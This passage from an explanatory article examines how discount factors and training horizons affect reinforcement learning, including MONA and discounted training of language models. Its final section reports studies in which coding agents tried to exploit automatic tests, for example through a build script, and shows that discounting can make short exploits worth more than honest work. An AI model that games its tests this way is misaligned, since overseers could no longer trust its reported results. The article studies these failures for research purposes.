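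In the programming experiment, MONA produced better programs than ordinary training, but Farquhar and colleagues had deliberately chosen a reward with a serious flaw. With an accurate reward, ordinary training should do at least as well. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They presented MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect.

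Shortening the horizon also doesn't reduce risk steadily. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the highest possible return, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Similarly, in the earlier fork between 10 on the left and 0, 50, −50 on the right, an agent goes left with a horizon of one step, right with two and left again with three.

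An agent can also find a hack longer than its horizon by accident. If the preparation happens to earn reward by itself, a short-sighted agent will do it for that reward, and the rest of the hack will then be within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but because of it they cannot prove that a given horizon excludes all hacks above a certain length.

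### Learning the approval

In most applications nobody can compute the approval exactly, so designers would have to learn it from data. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. One classifier predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent trained with accurate approval.

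Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most settings had a single run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect weak training rather than safe approval. The study also does not independently replicate the neural-network result, because the 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from the original data. Training with learned approval for the full million steps could make the agents competent or bring the hacking back.

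## Discounting in language models and other systems in use

The short-horizon training in the previous section is unusual, because language models normally learn with γ = 1. Yang and colleagues report in a 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for language models that nearly all training frameworks use this value and that researchers rarely try others.

In the usual setup, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The model receives a reward only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this setup.

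With γ = 1, the return from every token is the final reward, so an optimal policy maximizes the expected final reward for every prompt. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens is worth as much as one after 100. The contraction proof fails at γ = 1, but it isn't needed here because responses have a maximum length, so a planner could in principle work backwards from the last possible token.

The objective weights all rewards within an episode equally and gives no weight to rewards after the episode ends. When developers move from single answers to tasks that take hours, the horizon grows with the episode even though γ stays the same.

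The value of γ also depends on what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three choices: a token, a complete response, or a whole interaction with many responses and tool calls. If the whole interaction is one action, there is no later step to discount. The paper describes this as fixing γ at 1, but γ = 0 would give the same objective. So an agent with γ = 0 may get credit for the result of hours of work, which is very different from MONA, where the agent is myopic at each step.

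### Limits and penalties instead of a discount

Long responses take more time and computing power, so developers often want to shorten them. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a γ below 1 is impractical for this kind of training because it shrinks the reward for a correct ending. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would be worth 0.00004. The objection is much weaker at γ = 0.9999, where the same answer would be worth 0.90.

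Most developers leave γ at 1 and control response length in other ways. ThinkPrune gives no reward to responses above a token limit and tightens the limit as training proceeds. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows as a response runs further past a threshold. The table compares the reward for a correct answer under a discount, a token limit and a simple per-token penalty.

| Length in tokens | γ = 0.999 | Limit of 1,000 tokens | Cost of 0.0005 per token |
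| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

A length limit doesn't reward brevity below the limit. A discount and a fixed penalty per token both favour brevity at every length, but only the penalty lowers the return of a failed attempt. Suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens, the model has a 10% chance of solving it, and a solution earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, trying has an expected return of about 0.037, which is better than the 0 from giving up. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, trying has an expected return of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so giving up at once is better.

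### Discounted training for shorter reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a discount can shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful attempts take L steps on average. A success at step t is worth γ^(t−1), which is about 1 − (1−γ)(t−1) when γ is close to 1. The policy's expected return is therefore about

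p × [1 − (1−γ) × (L−1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes and the policy with the higher success rate has the higher return. If two policies have the same success rate, the shorter one has the higher return at any γ in this range. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest success rate and is the shortest of the policies that reach that rate. The proof covers any finite set of policies, so it doesn't require a network that can represent every policy.

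The approximation error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the maximum number of steps. For H = 2,048, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only if γ is above about 0.99993. The bound is a worst case, but it suggests a suitable γ for long responses is much closer to 1 than the 0.99 common in games.

An example with three policies shows what can go wrong at a lower γ. Two of them always succeed, taking four steps with probability q and three steps otherwise, where q is 0.5 for one policy and 0.8 for the other. The third takes only two steps but succeeds with probability p = 0.9. The table gives their discounted returns.

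| γ | Always succeeds, q = 0.5 | Always succeeds, q = 0.8 | Two steps, 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.770 | 0.745 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | 0.880 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |

At γ = 1 the two reliable policies tie, and at any γ slightly below 1 the quicker one is better. The unreliable policy matches the quicker reliable one when 0.9γ = 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³, or γ² + γ = 1.8, which gives γ ≈ 0.932. Below that value, the optimal agent accepts a 10% failure rate to save one or two steps. As with the vacuum cleaner at γ = 0.5, the reward is correct and the problem comes only from the discount factor.

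Ayoub and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. They didn't count the tokens of the final answer, and they didn't discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on one test fell by about 0.5–1.0%, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

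Ayoub and colleagues also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself, since a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Discounted models generate less text per attempt, so where necessary they adjusted the number of attempts to give both methods similar amounts of training text.

Two smaller models were trained and tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MATH, a harder set. Two larger models were trained on a different set of maths problems and evaluated on four other tests. The table gives the results for three of the four models.

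| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
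| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13–22% shorter for the smaller models, 14–22% shorter for Qwen2.5 14B, and 33–43% shorter for Phi-4. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on three tests and rose from 50.0% to 59.5% on AMC 2023.

The discounted models matched the undiscounted ones in accuracy partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. Of the discounted settings that did at least as well as γ = 1 in training, they reported the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that a good γ exists for these models and tests, but not that any mild discount is harmless. The gains in accuracy are also less certain than the savings in length. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there is fewer than two more correct answers.

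They also varied γ directly in an experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K. Lower values consistently shortened responses but could reduce accuracy, as the three-policy example predicts. They recommend using bisection to find the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy.

### Agents that take many turns

Liu and colleagues found a task where an agent learns a better strategy with discounting. Their agent, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, it was told whether the number was higher or lower. The quickest method is binary search, which means guessing the middle of the remaining range each time.

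Without a discount or a tight limit on turns, a model that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on does as well as one that uses binary search, because both always find the number. If the only reward is 1 for finding the number, binary search has an expected return of about 0.67 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.20 for counting upwards. In the experiment, lower discount factors reduced the number of turns towards the 5.6 that Liu and colleagues give for binary search. That figure is log₂ 50, but a perfect binary search averages 4.9 guesses and never needs more than six.

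A limit on turns can have a similar effect. If the agent has only six guesses, it must use something close to binary search to succeed every time. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work with GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient. But whoever sets the limit has to know roughly how many turns the task needs.

Discounting did much worse on more complicated tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where a typical request might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the others. Their method reruns the task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each newly passed check, as well as for finishing the task. They compared γ = 0.95 per turn with γ = 1 for both this method and an existing one, GiGPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training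 runs.

| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

With γ = 0.95, ProCredit's 4- and 9-billion-parameter models took 9% and 20% fewer turns than models trained with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy also fell, mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns. Ma and colleagues call this effect a "length tax".

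These results are consistent with Ayoub and colleagues' theory. At γ = 0.95, ten extra turns reduce the value of a success by 40%, so a policy that finishes ten turns sooner has a higher return even if it succeeds only two thirds as often. Ayoub and colleagues searched for a γ that preserved accuracy, whereas Ma and colleagues fixed γ at GiGPO's default, so a milder discount might have done less harm.

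### Game agents

In games, developers often start with a low γ and raise it as the agent improves. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. In one training run, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward's weight halved every five minutes instead of every 46 seconds.

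Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the final system's effective horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds of game time. Even at 840 seconds, a win 45 minutes away has a weight of only about 4%, so the agents depended on intermediate rewards, such as those for collecting resources, to guide their early play.

Berner and colleagues also tested the horizon separately by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and continuing its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains diminished. But the longest horizons weren't essential, since a second agent trained from scratch reached the original's level with a horizon of only 6 minutes.

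For agents that play Atari games, γ is also a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the goal. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) notes that these games are episodic and that their true objective has γ = 1, but that agents often score higher when they train with a lower value. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that raising γ from 0.97 to 0.997 during training worked better than keeping it fixed.

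### Recommender systems

Most recommender systems have much shorter horizons. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting how likely a user is to engage briefly with each item and showing the item with the highest probability, which favours clickbait.

Researchers at Google and YouTube tried a longer horizon in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). Their method, SlateQ, uses a form of Q-learning to estimate how each recommended item affects long-term engagement, and they tested it in live experiments on YouTube. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), designers of such systems choose γ to reflect the expected length of a session. For sessions that average 20 videos, this would give γ = 0.95. This choice assumes that a session is equally likely to end after each video, although users may leave because of what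 the system shows them.

A longer horizon helps only if the system can detect the long-term effects. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models a user whose satisfaction changes slowly and is hidden from the system. Provocative content increases engagement now and lowers satisfaction later, but the effect of each recommendation is small and hard to distinguish from noise.

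Another approach is to predict the long-term effect and include it in the score for the current recommendation. *Impatient Bandits* describes a system for Spotify that combines a prediction of brief engagement with a forecast of how strongly users will form a lasting habit of listening to an item. The forecast provides the foresight, much as the overseer's approval does in MONA. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) also reports that a short-horizon method can improve long-term results if it estimates how recommendations change users' behaviour between sessions.

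There is little public evidence on whether longer horizons have reduced clickbait in practice. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that few publications cover the long-term effects of recommender systems in industry. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that companies have had to explicitly lower the ranking of clickbait and angry content. A decline in clickbait on a platform may therefore not be due to a longer horizon.

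Public datasets are a poor substitute for live tests. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) varied γ from 0 to 0.99 on datasets of user reviews and found that rewards gradually fell as γ rose. The researchers suspect that recommendations in these datasets have almost no long-term effects, in which case a higher γ only adds noise.

### Reward hacking by frontier models

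Developers now give language-model agents software tasks that take hours, and use automatic tests to judge whether the agents have succeeded. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited agents' work on 20 such tasks. On 15 of them, an agent tried to exploit the tests in at least one run, and on 10, at least one run went far enough to count as an exploit. None of the exploits earned any reward.

Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In a task to rewrite the Kubernetes software in the programming language Rust, one of them used a build script, which runs automatically when a program is compiled. MONA targets long, multi-step hacks like this. Ordinary undiscounted training would reinforce every step of a hack that succeeded.

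But discounting the final reward could make cheating more attractive. *SWE-Marathon* found that attempted exploits used 5–45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. If an honest solution takes 1,000 steps and an exploit that passes the tests takes 300, each is worth 1 at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.999 the exploit is worth 0.74 and the honest solution 0.37. A length penalty also favors the shorter exploit.

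The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models from several leading laboratories on chains of linked tasks. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. Their rate rose sharply at five tasks and then levelled off. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were among the models with elevated rates, while the Claude 4.5 models and GPT-4o had rates near zero. The benchmark's developers link the difference to how much of the models' training relied on reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in many other ways.

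*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar trend in coding agents. Its measure of reward hacking was at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on tasks whose solution had more than 25,000. Less capable models tended to hack more.

None of these three studies isolates the training horizon as a cause, because they vary task length rather than γ or how far ahead training assigns credit. Longer tasks also give agents more files to inspect and more weaknesses to find. *SpecBench* attributes its trend mainly to the growing number of parts that must work together, and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tentatively attributes the jump at five tasks to a structural cause.

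A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same tasks and change only how far ahead rewards count towards the credit each action gets. The MONA experiments did this, but only on small problems. Ayoub et al. and Ma et al. varied γ in language-model training, but measured accuracy and length, not reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may become more pronounced when a model can work towards it over many steps, but leaves the question to future research.
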